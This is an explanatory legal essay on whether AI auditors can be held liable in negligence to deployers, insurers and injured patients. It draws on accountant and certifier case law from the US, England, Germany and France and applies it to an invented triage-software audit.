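# How negligence law on auditors and certifiers applies to AI auditors

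## What AI auditors do and what someone suing them must prove

An AI auditor is a person or firm, outside the company that developed an AI system, that tests the system or the company's practices and reports the result. The client is usually the developer, but other people often act on the report, such as a hospital or employer deciding whether to use the system (a deployer), an insurer deciding whether to cover it, a regulator, or a job applicant who reads the result on a web page. If the auditor is careless and the report is wrong, some of these people may lose money or be injured. Most of them have no contract with the auditor, which makes them third parties, and their main recourse is negligence law. Courts developed that law in cases about accountants, surveyors and product testers.

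What a third party can complain of depends on what the auditor put in writing, and the word "audit" covers very different documents.

### Narrow tests: bias audits in New York City

Some audits measure a single property of a single system. Bias audits of hiring tools are well-documented examples because of the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.

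To test a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selected, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share to get an impact ratio. In the city's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor counts how many in each group scored above the median. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined, and must also state how many people were left out because their group was unknown. The law sets no pass mark, and the city's guidance confirms that it requires no particular action whatever the results.

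The employer must make sure the tool is audited, but either the employer or the tool's vendor can hire the auditor. Several employers can share an audit, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on one based entirely on other employers' data. Auditors need no licence or approval from the city, but they must have had no part in making or using the tool and have no financial interest in the vendor or the employer. The employer then posts a summary of the audit on its website, where anyone, including applicants, can read it. The law imposes its duties on employers and employment agencies, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, and preserves candidates' right to bring civil actions. It has no rule for cases where the auditor gets the numbers wrong.

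Auditors make mistakes, or at least leave a lot out. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of these audits by 11 auditors. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked this information for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Public enforcement has done little to correct these problems. The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk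 for employers* (2026).

In a lawsuit, a statement that a tool "passed" an audit is much easier to attack than a reported impact ratio, because it claims much more. If the auditor calculated the ratio correctly from data it described honestly, the ratio is a true statement, even if the tool discriminates in a way the calculation could not detect.

### Reviews of a developer's safety practices

A review of how a company manages risk covers more ground and leaves more to judgment. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for such reviews at companies that build "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. The auditor checks the company's safety and security claims and compares its practices with relevant standards, using non-public material such as internal risk assessments, incident reports and staff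 interviews. The auditor's report gives the scope of the work, its conclusions and reasoning, recommendations, and an assurance level from 1 to 4. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor takes much of what the company supplies on trust. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. The stated level will matter to a reader who later sues, because it is the auditor's own account of how much it checked.

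Under this plan, the company's board and executives receive the full report, regulators sometimes do, and outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. Yet the audits are largely meant for outsiders to rely on. Brundage and colleagues want businesses to be able to depend on a shared audit instead of testing a model themselves, and insurers to use audits in pricing their cover. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, because auditors who depended on a few large clients for income failed badly at Enron and Wirecard. Practice in December 2025 was far from this plan. Most evaluators could only query a model from outside, and they typically worked under confidential one-off contracts on a system that the company might change soon afterwards.

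Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing* that governments should make audits compulsory, with professional auditors following set standards under official oversight. They say an audit should examine a system's data, model and deployment. In their hypothetical example, an insurance agency's pricing system overcharges certain neighbourhoods, and an auditor with inside access traces the fault to old accident data that a customer could never have seen.

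Illinois has now adopted part of that programme. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Act requires annual independent audits, unlike the California and New York laws on which legislators modelled it. The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

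The developer chooses the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the findings. It must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

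In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the audit's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Much of what the auditor certifies is compliance with a framework that the developer wrote for itself. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer could follow its framework fully and still release a model that causes harm, in which case an auditor who reported full compliance would have made no mistake.

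The statute barely addresses auditors' own errors. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to developers, as do its penalties for breaking that ban or skipping the audit. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act creates no private right of action, so individuals cannot sue over a breach of the Act itself, but it leaves every existing right and remedy in place. A third party who wants to sue an Illinois auditor for carelessness must therefore rely on ordinary negligence law.

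The Act also doesn't set up a body to license or inspect auditors, which Farley and Lansang would regard as half the purpose of such a law. Other states have started with this kind of oversight. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article from an advocacy group, describes a California registry that firms must join before offering AI audits, a companion law (SB 813) on standards, and a Virginia study of licensing.

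### Certificates of conformity

A certifier declares that a product meets a standard, often through a seal, listing or certificate. The maker pays for the certification, and buyers read the result. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation. Companies choose to pay for its certification where customers avoid goods without a trusted mark. In the European Union, some products cannot go on sale until a notified body, an organisation designated for this under EU law, has assessed them.

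A bias audit reports figures and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions, whereas a certificate states only that the product conforms. The buyer sees none of the data behind the certificate, so can't tell if the test was poor.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and the rules in later sections apply to it.

A developer sells software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. It hires an auditor, whose report states that the system missed no emergency in 1,000 test cases. But the developer had trained the system on those same cases, so the result may reflect little more than memorized answers. On new patients, the system misses an emergency about once in every 1,000 cases. A hospital reads the report and buys the system, then discovers the problem and spends $2 million replacing the system. An insurer that also relied on the report pays $4 million in claims. One patient,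 whose condition the system rated as minor, goes home and suffers a serious injury. The developer is insolvent.

Neither New York City's law nor the Illinois Act covers this audit, which the developer commissioned voluntarily. The patient may also have a claim against the hospital, but because the developer can't pay, the auditor is the obvious defendant for all three.

### The elements of negligence

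In the United States and England, a claimant must prove that the auditor owed them a duty of care, that the auditor breached it, that the breach caused them harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the claimant or a class of people that includes them. An auditor breaches it by doing worse than a reasonably competent auditor would have done.

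In the invented case, breach looks like the easiest element to prove. Keeping test cases separate from training cases is basic practice in machine learning, and an auditor who never asked where the test cases came from would struggle to defend that omission. Breach is less clear if the developer lied about their source.

To prove causation, the hospital must show that it would have acted differently after a careful audit. Suppose the auditor had used 1,000 fresh cases. A system that misses one case in 1,000 would still get through them without a miss about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000), so a faultless audit might have produced the same finding. Civil courts generally ask only what is more likely than not, and a 63% chance of at least one miss meets that standard. The auditor's lawyers would then ask whether one miss in 1,000 would have stopped the hospital from buying the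 system, particularly if its nurses miss more. The hospital's best reply is probably that a careful auditor would have discovered and disclosed where the original cases came from, and that no hospital would have bought the system based on such a test. The patient must prove a longer chain of causation, from the report to the hospital's purchase to one wrong rating on one day.

A negligence claim fails if the auditor owed the claimant no duty of care, and this is the most common reason third parties' claims fail. A client can point to a contract, but a third party has to persuade the court that the auditor should have had people like them in mind. The law imposes no general duty to be careful towards everyone who might read what one writes. The judge can often decide whether there was a duty at the start of the case, on the facts as the claimant alleges them, so a claim may end before anyone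 has to explain under oath how the auditor chose its 1,000 cases.

### Why financial loss is harder to recover than physical harm

Whether a duty exists depends heavily on what the claimant lost. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or damage to the claimant's property. The hospital's $2 million loss is purely economic because the system damaged nothing the hospital owned and was only worth less than the hospital paid. The insurer's $4 million loss is also purely economic. The claims it paid may trace back to injured patients, but the insurer itself lost only money. Separately, an insurer that pays a claim can sometimes take over its policyholder's own claim. The patient's injury is physical harm, and the resulting medical bills and lost wages count as part of it.

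The usual justification for treating financial loss differently from physical injury is that financial loss has no natural limit. Any number of people can read one report and risk any amount of money on it, so an auditor who earned a modest fee could face claims many times larger from people it had never heard of. A faulty machine injures only the people near it. Hospitals and insurers can also protect themselves by demanding a warranty, running their own tests or charging a higher premium, while a patient cannot. Most legal systems also give more weight to physical injury than to financial loss.

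The first of these arguments weakens when the product is software. The same triage system may run in hundreds of hospitals at once, and one flaw can injure patients in all of them, so physical harm can spread almost as widely as financial loss. The distinction is also awkward for the hospital, because the law classes the $2 million it spent to stop the system from hurting people as pure economic loss. If the hospital had waited and a patient had been hurt as a result, that patient would have had the stronger kind of claim.

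Countries differ in how they treat pure economic loss. American and English courts allow recovery for it only within limits, which for auditors depend largely on how close the claimant was to the audit. The main negligence provision of Germany's Civil Code protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not wealth as such. The French code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another to repair it, and has no separate category for financial loss. In most of these systems, the hospital and the insurer therefore start with weaker claims than the patient, even though the developer most likely wanted the report for them and the patient had probably never heard of the auditor.

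## Liability to deployers and insurers who lose money

Courts differ widely on which readers of an audit report can sue a careless auditor for purely financial loss. Most of the leading cases concern accountants.

### Near-privity

Privity is the legal relation between the parties to a contract. New York requires a link between auditor and claimant that is almost as close, called near-privity.

The rule goes back to Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. Accountants had certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1.07 million when it was actually insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of invented sales into the ledger, and the auditors could not say that they had looked at the 17 invoices behind the entry. They knew that Stern borrowed heavily and would show the balance sheet to lenders, and they supplied 32 numbered, certified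 copies, but nobody told them who would get the copies. One went to a finance company, which lent Stern money and lost it.

In *Ultramares v. Touche*, Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but threw out the lender's $187,576 negligence verdict. Otherwise, he wrote, a mere slip could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He distinguished the earlier *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers owed the buyer a duty because informing the buyer was the point of the job, whereas the audit in *Ultramares* was mainly for Stern, the company being audited.

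Cardozo let the lender's fraud claim go to a new trial. The auditors had certified, as a fact they knew, that the balance sheet matched the books, and claiming knowledge one doesn't have can be fraud even if one believes the statement. Auditors owe the duty not to commit fraud to all the creditors and investors they could expect to see the certificate. An AI auditor runs the same risk if it states, without having checked, that a system had never been exposed to the test cases.

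New York's highest court restated the negligence rule in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), with three conditions:

1. The auditor knew that the report would serve a particular purpose.
2. A party known to the auditor was meant to rely on it for that purpose.
3. The auditor did something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the reliance.

The New York court decided two cases together. It allowed a claim by a lender that had met and corresponded with the auditor, but not claims by lenders that alleged only that the auditor knew or should have known of their reliance. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), Chief Justice Lucas pointed out that the New York court gave no reason for the third condition. Under that condition, an auditor hired expressly to reassure a known lender might escape liability by never speaking to it.

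### A limited group of intended readers

Most states take a middle position, according to *Liability of Accountants for Negligent Auditing* (Feinman, 2003). They follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often adopt. Section 552 covers negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that causes a loss to someone who justifiably relies on it. The supplier must have given the information in the course of business, or with some other financial interest, to guide others in their business transactions.

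Subsection (2) restricts who can sue. The claimant must belong to a limited group that the supplier intends the information to guide, or knows its client intends it to guide. The loss must also come from a transaction that the supplier intends the information to influence, or knows its client intends it to influence, or from a substantially similar transaction.

In the Restatement's examples, as Lucas recounts them, liability depends on what the auditor knew. If the client says it needs the audit for a $50,000 bank loan, the auditor is liable to whichever bank lends the money, even if nobody named it. If the auditor agreed that only one specified bank would see the report, other lenders cannot recover. An auditor who knows only that companies customarily show audits to lenders and investors is not liable to them.

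Lucas adopted subsection (2) for California in a case about Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers. Its auditor, Arthur Young, approved accounts showing a $69,000 profit for 1982. The investors' expert put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million and listed over 40 failings in the audit. The company went bankrupt in September 1983, and a jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for negligence. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that only the client can sue for negligence in an audit. Intended readers can sue for negligent misrepresentation, but the jury had already rejected that claim.

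The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2020), which succeeds the earlier Restatement on economic harm, keeps both limits in section 5. It also recognizes no general duty to avoid unintentionally causing economic loss.

### Any foreseeable reader

The New Jersey Supreme Court went much further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). The claimants had sold their businesses for shares in a company whose audited accounts turned out to be fraudulent, and the shares became worthless. The court held that auditors owe a duty to anyone they should reasonably foresee will receive the accounts from the company for proper business purposes. It expected wider liability to produce more careful audits, with clients and their customers bearing most of the cost. Lucas objected to requiring that readers get the accounts from the company, because someone who gets them from a stockbroker is just as foreseeable.

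High courts in Wisconsin and Mississippi endorsed similar rules, but few others followed. In 1995 New Jersey's legislature replaced the rule for accountants with one close to New York's. The new rule requires that the accountant knew a specifically identified claimant would rely on the work in a specified transaction, and conveyed that understanding directly to the claimant.

### England: the purpose of the report

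In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in a company and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a £1.3 million profit. Caparo alleged that the company had lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty, because Parliament required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise the directors, not to help people decide whether to buy shares. To win, an investor would have to show that the auditor knew that the report would reach them, individually or as part of an identifiable class, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that they would very likely rely on it.

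The purpose of an auditor's advice also limits which losses can be recovered. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton*, the UK Supreme Court (2021) considered an auditor's wrong advice on how a small lender could account for interest rate swaps. The lender was the auditor's client, so the dispute was about the extent of the auditor's duty. According to Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP*, this depends on the purpose of the advice, judged objectively. The lender recovered the cost of getting out of swaps that it would not have bought if the advice had been correct, but the court halved the damages because the lender had also been careless (Conventus Law, 2021).

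If the triage report's purpose was to tell hospitals how often the system misses emergencies, the $2 million replacement cost falls within that purpose. The cost would fall outside it if the system worked well but the hospital had to replace it because the insolvent developer stopped supporting it. The hospital could say that it would never have bought the system without the report, but a report on accuracy gives no assurance about the developer's finances.

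### The hospital and the insurer

The table shows the likely result for the hospital under each rule, varying only what the auditor knew when it issued the report. The results are not certain because courts have so far applied these rules mainly to accountants.

| What the auditor knew | Near-privity | Section 552 | *Rosenblum* | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This hospital would use the report to decide whether to buy | Duty only if the auditor also dealt with the hospital | Duty | Duty | Duty |
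| Hospitals considering the system would see it, but no names | No duty | Depends on how limited the group is | Duty | Depends on how identifiable the class is |
| The developer would post it online for general use | No duty | No duty | Duty if the hospital got it from the developer for business purposes | No duty |

The situation in the middle row is probably the most common, and its outcome is the hardest to predict. Five hospitals in the last round of a tender look like a limited group, but all the hospitals in the country probably don't. Feinman calls the section 552 standard "notably diffuse" and finds that courts apply it in ways ranging from near-privity to foreseeability, so two states that both follow it could reach different results on the same facts.

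The insurer's own claim is weaker. The auditor may know that hospitals will use its report to choose software, but insuring those hospitals is a different kind of transaction, with a different amount at stake. In one of the Restatement's examples, a business considers selling goods to the audited company on credit, then buys a controlling interest instead. It cannot recover from the auditor, because the change materially increased the auditor's risk. The insurer would have a much stronger claim if the developer had told the auditor that named insurers would use the report to set their premiums. Even if insurers routinely used AI audits to set premiums, that custom alone would not give the auditor the notice that section 552 requires.

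### A security assessor in place of an accountant

The closest technical parallel is a lawsuit over a data breach. CardSystems, which processed card payments, hired the technology company Savvis to get it certified under Visa's security rules. In June 2004 Savvis reported "Full Compliance". Merrick Bank, which had refused to let CardSystems handle its transactions without certification, then let it start. In May 2005 CardSystems disclosed that hackers had broken in, exposing as many as 40 million card numbers. A forensic report found that CardSystems had been storing unencrypted card data for more than five years, including when Savvis approved it. Merrick sued Savvis for $16 million, essentially the amount Merrick had paid to satisfy the claims of banks that had issued the cards, according to InfoLawGroup's *Security Assessor Sued in CardSystems Breach* (2009).

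In *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al*, Savvis argued that Merrick was just one of many banks that might have worked with CardSystems. Merrick said that only seven banks had sought to do so. It had also made its arrangement with CardSystems conditional on the certificate, and it alleged that Savvis meant the report to influence banks in that position. Jorgenson (2010) applied section 552(2) as Arizona courts do for other professionals and let the case proceed. A hospital that agrees to buy a system only if it passes an audit could make much the same argument as Merrick.

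The judge had earlier dismissed claims against Savvis by Cumis, which insured credit unions that had issued affected cards, because Savvis had said nothing to Cumis or its policyholders that distinguished them from everyone else in the Visa and MasterCard systems. The hypothetical insurer's claim could fail for the same reason.

The Merrick ruling carries limited weight because Jorgenson had to assume that the bank's allegations were true, and decided only that they described a valid claim. She did not find that Savvis had been careless or that Merrick had justifiably relied on the report. Two banks later brought a similar suit against Trustwave, which had assessed the retailer Target before a breach of 40 million card numbers, but withdrew it within about a week without giving a reason, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*.

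### When an insurer sues in its policyholder's place

Through subrogation, an insurer takes over its policyholder's claim, so it doesn't need its own connection to the auditor. Horvitz & Levy, a law firm, describes a California case in which a claims administrator hired by Bank of America authorized unnecessary surgery that left a worker paralyzed. The bank's insurer, National Union, paid more than $1 million. The trial court held that the administrator owed the insurer no duty, but the appeal court let the insurer's claims go ahead, including its subrogation claim in the bank's place.

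If the invented insurer covered the hospital, it could sue the auditor for the losses it had paid, provided the hospital was an intended reader of the report. If it covered the developer, its claim would be stronger in one respect, because the developer was the auditor's client and could sue on the contract. But the insurer would also take on the weaknesses of the developer's claim. A cap on liability in the audit contract would bind the insurer, and the auditor would point out that the developer had trained the system on the test cases.

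A policyholder can also waive its rights. In *Cumis Insurance Society Inc v. Merrick Bank Corporation et al* (Jorgenson, 2010), Merrick argued that at least 92 of the insurer's credit unions had released it from liability when they accepted compensation through Visa. Their claims came to about $3.2 million. The judge granted Merrick's motion in part.

### Reliance and disclaimers

A third party must have relied on the audit report to have a claim. If nobody at the hospital read it, or the hospital would have bought the system anyway, the claim fails however bad the audit was. Lucas doubted that the Osborne investors had relied on the accounts, since they were chasing a quick profit from a fast-growing company. Timing also matters, and Arizona courts have rejected a claim by home buyers who received a careless appraisal only after committing to the purchase.

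Reliance must also be justifiable. If the report disclosed that the developer had chosen all 1,000 test cases, the auditor could argue that a hospital with its own data scientists should have asked whether the system had been trained on them. A small clinic could more reasonably rely on the result without asking.

Auditors try to prevent others from relying on a report by writing that it is for the client alone. Under section 552 this can work, because the statement is evidence of whom the auditor meant to guide. It is weaker evidence if the auditor knows the client will pass the report on. Savvis had stamped every page "Not for redistribution", but Jorgenson would not end the case on that basis, partly because evidence about normal practice in the business might change how the stamp should be read. A stamp like that would make even less sense on an audit under the Illinois Act, since the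 developer must publish a redacted copy.

A signed term protects the auditor better than a notice does. A hospital that agreed not to rely on the report in return for seeing it in full would struggle to show justifiable reliance. In England a notice can prevent a duty from arising, but the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts disregard unreasonable notices. The House of Lords did so in *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1990) for the buyer of a modest house who had relied on a surveyor's valuation. A court would be less likely to do so for a hospital or insurer with its own lawyers.

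### Audits required by law, and laws that protect accountants

Third parties outside the limited group may be able to recover under Section 552(3). It makes someone with a public duty to give information liable to anyone the duty is meant to protect, for losses in the transactions in which it is meant to protect them. The Restatement's comments mention public officials, such as recording clerks, and private companies that must file information for the public's benefit.

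Section 552(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which extends liability to the people a public duty to give information is meant to protect, probably won't help many readers of AI audits. New York City's hiring law places its duties on employers, so an auditor can argue that it had no public duty to inform anyone. The argument for liability is stronger in Illinois, where the Act prescribes what the auditor must report and requires the lead auditor to certify it. But that Act is aimed at catastrophic harm, and a hospital that wasted money on a poor product is hardly the kind of victim it was meant to protect. A court could also read the purpose of a required AI audit narrowly, as the House of Lords did with the statutory company audit in *Caparo*. California hasn't adopted subsection (3), since Chief Justice Lucas's opinion in *Bily v. Arthur Young* adopted subsection (2) without endorsing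 the rest of the section.

Some states instead protect accountants by statute. Lucas counted four that had enacted privity or near-privity rules by 1992. Illinois shields people and firms licensed under its accounting law from non-clients' negligence claims, unless they knew that the client's primary intent was for the work to benefit or influence the claimant. The statute doesn't cover an AI testing company without an accounting licence, and the new AI audit law requires expertise in frontier model safety, not a licence. An accounting firm that did the same audit could argue that the shield applied. New Jersey's 1995 statute also covers only accountants, so a hospital could argue that *Rosenblum* still governs everyone else.

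### Whether the reasons for a narrow duty fit AI audits

Lucas thought that a duty to every foreseeable reader would make auditors pay far more than their share of the blame. The client prepares the accounts, controls the records and decides who sees the report. When the client collapses, the auditor is the only solvent party left. An audit opinion also depends on many judgments, unlike the weight of a load of beans. These points apply to an AI auditor that reviews documents the developer has supplied. They apply less well to an auditor that runs its own test, because a result such as "no misses in 1,000 cases" is a measurement the auditor made itself. But only one buyer relied on the bean weighers, so the comparison supports a duty to hospitals the auditor knew about and gives little support for a duty to those that found the report online.

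He also argued that lenders and investors can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit, asking for better terms or dealing directly with the auditor. A large hospital group or an insurer could insist on a letter in which the auditor accepts responsibility to it. Testing the system itself would be harder. If the system misses one case in every 1,000, a hospital would need to test about 3,000 fresh cases for a 95% chance of seeing a single miss. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had objected in 1983 that lenders who cannot sue the auditor must absorb their losses or hire their own accountants, which raises the cost of credit. Similarly, a shared AI audit would be of little use if every hospital had to repeat it.

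Lucas saw no evidence that wider liability would improve audits, and feared that auditors would avoid young industries where clients often fail. Shore (2000), in *Watching the Watchdog*, argues that auditors should be liable to any investor who reasonably relies on their report, because auditors can charge risky clients more and spread losses across many clients. A large accounting firm can do this, but an AI auditor with a few big clients and little claims history has a much harder time pricing the risk. Feinman reviewed the empirical research on accountants' liability and found that it did not settle the dispute.

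## Liability to people injured by a certified system

Courts developed the rules in section 552 and *Caparo* for people who lost money. Under either rule, the claim of the patient whom the triage system sent home would fail because the patient never saw the audit report. When someone suffers bodily injury, however, American and English courts mainly ask whether the auditor should have foreseen that carelessness would endanger people like the claimant, and whether it took on work meant to keep them safe.

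### Two American rules for physical harm

Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who carelessly gives another person false information is liable if that person reasonably relies on it and the resulting action causes physical harm. The victim can be the person who relied on the information, or a third person whom the supplier should have expected the action to endanger. The supplier can be careless in checking the information or in communicating it.

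Section 324A covers negligent undertaking, which means carelessly performing a service that one should recognise as necessary to protect others from physical harm. It applies whether or not the service was paid for, and it covers damage to property as well as injury. The claimant must also prove one of three further conditions:

- (a) the carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- (b) the defendant had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person;
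- (c) the harm occurred because the client or the injured person relied on the defendant's work.

### Seals, listings and blood banks

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, then slipped on her kitchen floor. The magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. She alleged that the magazine had not tested the shoes or had tested them carelessly. A California appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because the magazine had presented itself as an independent expert and profited from the trust this created. The court refused to make the magazine liable without proof of carelessness, reasoning that a magazine that endorses a brand doesn't examine each pair and shouldn't be liable for one badly made pair. That reasoning is less useful to an AI auditor because every copy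 of a software version has the same flaws.

Two other courts relied on section 324A. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), an extinguisher exploded and injured a man. Underwriters' Laboratories had tested and approved the design, and a federal court in Delaware allowed the negligence claim against it to continue. In *FNS Mortgage v. Pacific General Group* (1994), a plumbing officials' association had listed plastic pipe as meeting its standards, and defective pipe was installed in an apartment complex. A California appeal court held that the association owed the building's owner a duty of care in listing products. None of these three rulings found that the certifier had been careless.

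In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a New Jersey jury found the association 30% at fault for William Snyder's HIV infection. Snyder contracted the virus from a transfusion in 1984, before a test for it was available. The association set standards for blood banks and inspected them, but had not recommended an indirect test that would have screened out many infected donors. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict because the association had encouraged hospitals, patients and regulators to depend on its standards.

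In *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), a California appeal court reached the opposite result in the case of a child infected in the same period. Scientists were still arguing about the risk and about the value of indirect testing, and the court did not want to make a standard-setter liable for the position it took in that argument. The ruling would help an AI auditor if experts disagreed about its methods at the time, but it would do little for the triage auditor, whose mistake was not a matter of scientific debate.

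### England: a ship and an aircraft

English courts have treated lost cargo and an injured passenger differently. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1995), a cargo ship developed a crack in its hull. A surveyor from a classification society, a body that certifies ships as fit to sail, first called for permanent repairs and then accepted temporary ones. The ship sank about a week later. The cargo owners could recover only a small part of their loss from the shipowner, so they sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords held that the society owed them no duty of care. It reasoned that international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, that both sides carried insurance, and that the threat of liability might make societies more defensive in work that protects lives at sea. Because the cargo was physically lost, the case shows that physical damage to property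 does not by itself guarantee a duty of care.

In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an inspector certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly, although the owner had allegedly fitted a gearbox that did not suit the propeller. The aircraft crashed and injured a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that, if the allegations were true, the inspector and the association he worked for owed the passenger a duty of care. English law has long required people to avoid causing foreseeable bodily injury, and the aircraft could not lawfully have flown without the certificate. The passenger had also made no bargain about risk like the one that counted against the cargo owners.

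### The breast implant litigation

Thousands of women have sued TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV was PIP's notified body, and from 1997 it certified the company's quality system. In 2004 it also certified the implants' design file, which specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. PIP had begun using an unauthorised gel in late 2002. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. By then nearly a million defective implants had been sold worldwide, and TÜV had made 13 visits without reporting a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

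One claimant, a German woman named Schmitt, had her implants removed on medical advice and sought €40,000, according to DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017). She argued that TÜV would have found the fraud if it had visited without warning or looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the EU's medical devices directive required. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but must take all the steps necessary to do its job if there is evidence that a device may not comply. The court also held that the notified body's role is meant to protect patients, but that whether they can claim damages from it depends on national law.

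Schmitt then lost in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice held in June 2017 that TÜV had done what the directive required and could rely on the documents PIP gave it (Langenbucher 2026, *AI Gatekeepers*).

In 2020 the same court ruled in another PIP case that patients had no claim under the manufacturer's contract with the notified body, but could have one under section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which makes people liable if they culpably break a law intended to protect others. *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, by Winau, Kaiser and colleagues, sets out the court's reasoning. Under German law, outsiders can benefit from a contract between two other parties only if the client had an interest in protecting them through it. The court found no such interest, because PIP had hired TÜV to gain access to the market. It accepted that patients could have a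 claim under section 823(2) partly because a notified body already risks a claim from the manufacturer if it is too strict. If patients could not sue when it was too lenient, it would have a financial incentive to approve products.

This did not lead to compensation in Germany. The last German claim failed in 2023, after more than 240 decisions in TÜV's favour, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). The company says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

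French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to distributors and several hundred patients, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris appeal court then found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

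In a second group of cases, the Toulon commercial court held TÜV liable again in 2017. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld the ruling in February 2021. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 who had not shown that their implants were the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported awards of €3,000 each.

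The evidence against TÜV came from PIP's purchasing records. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) reports the criminal investigation's finding that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its database but left the Nusil figures unchanged. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits. TÜV argued that matching gel orders to implants was a complex accounting exercise that nobody could expect without some earlier sign of trouble. The French judges treated the mismatch as that sign, and said it justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have shown that something was wrong.

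The Cour de cassation therefore upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties. It quashed the ruling on damages because the appeal court had contradicted itself. That court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud started in late 2002 and TÜV's first chance to spot the mismatch was an audit in November 2004. On the same day, the Cour de cassation also quashed the Paris court's time limit and a Versailles ruling against more than 200 women living in Sweden, and sent all the cases to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that Lyon's judgments could be appealed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites French rulings from January and June 2024 that again held the certifier could be liable. In France, TÜV's breach is therefore settled, but it is not settled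 which women TÜV must compensate or how much it owes them.

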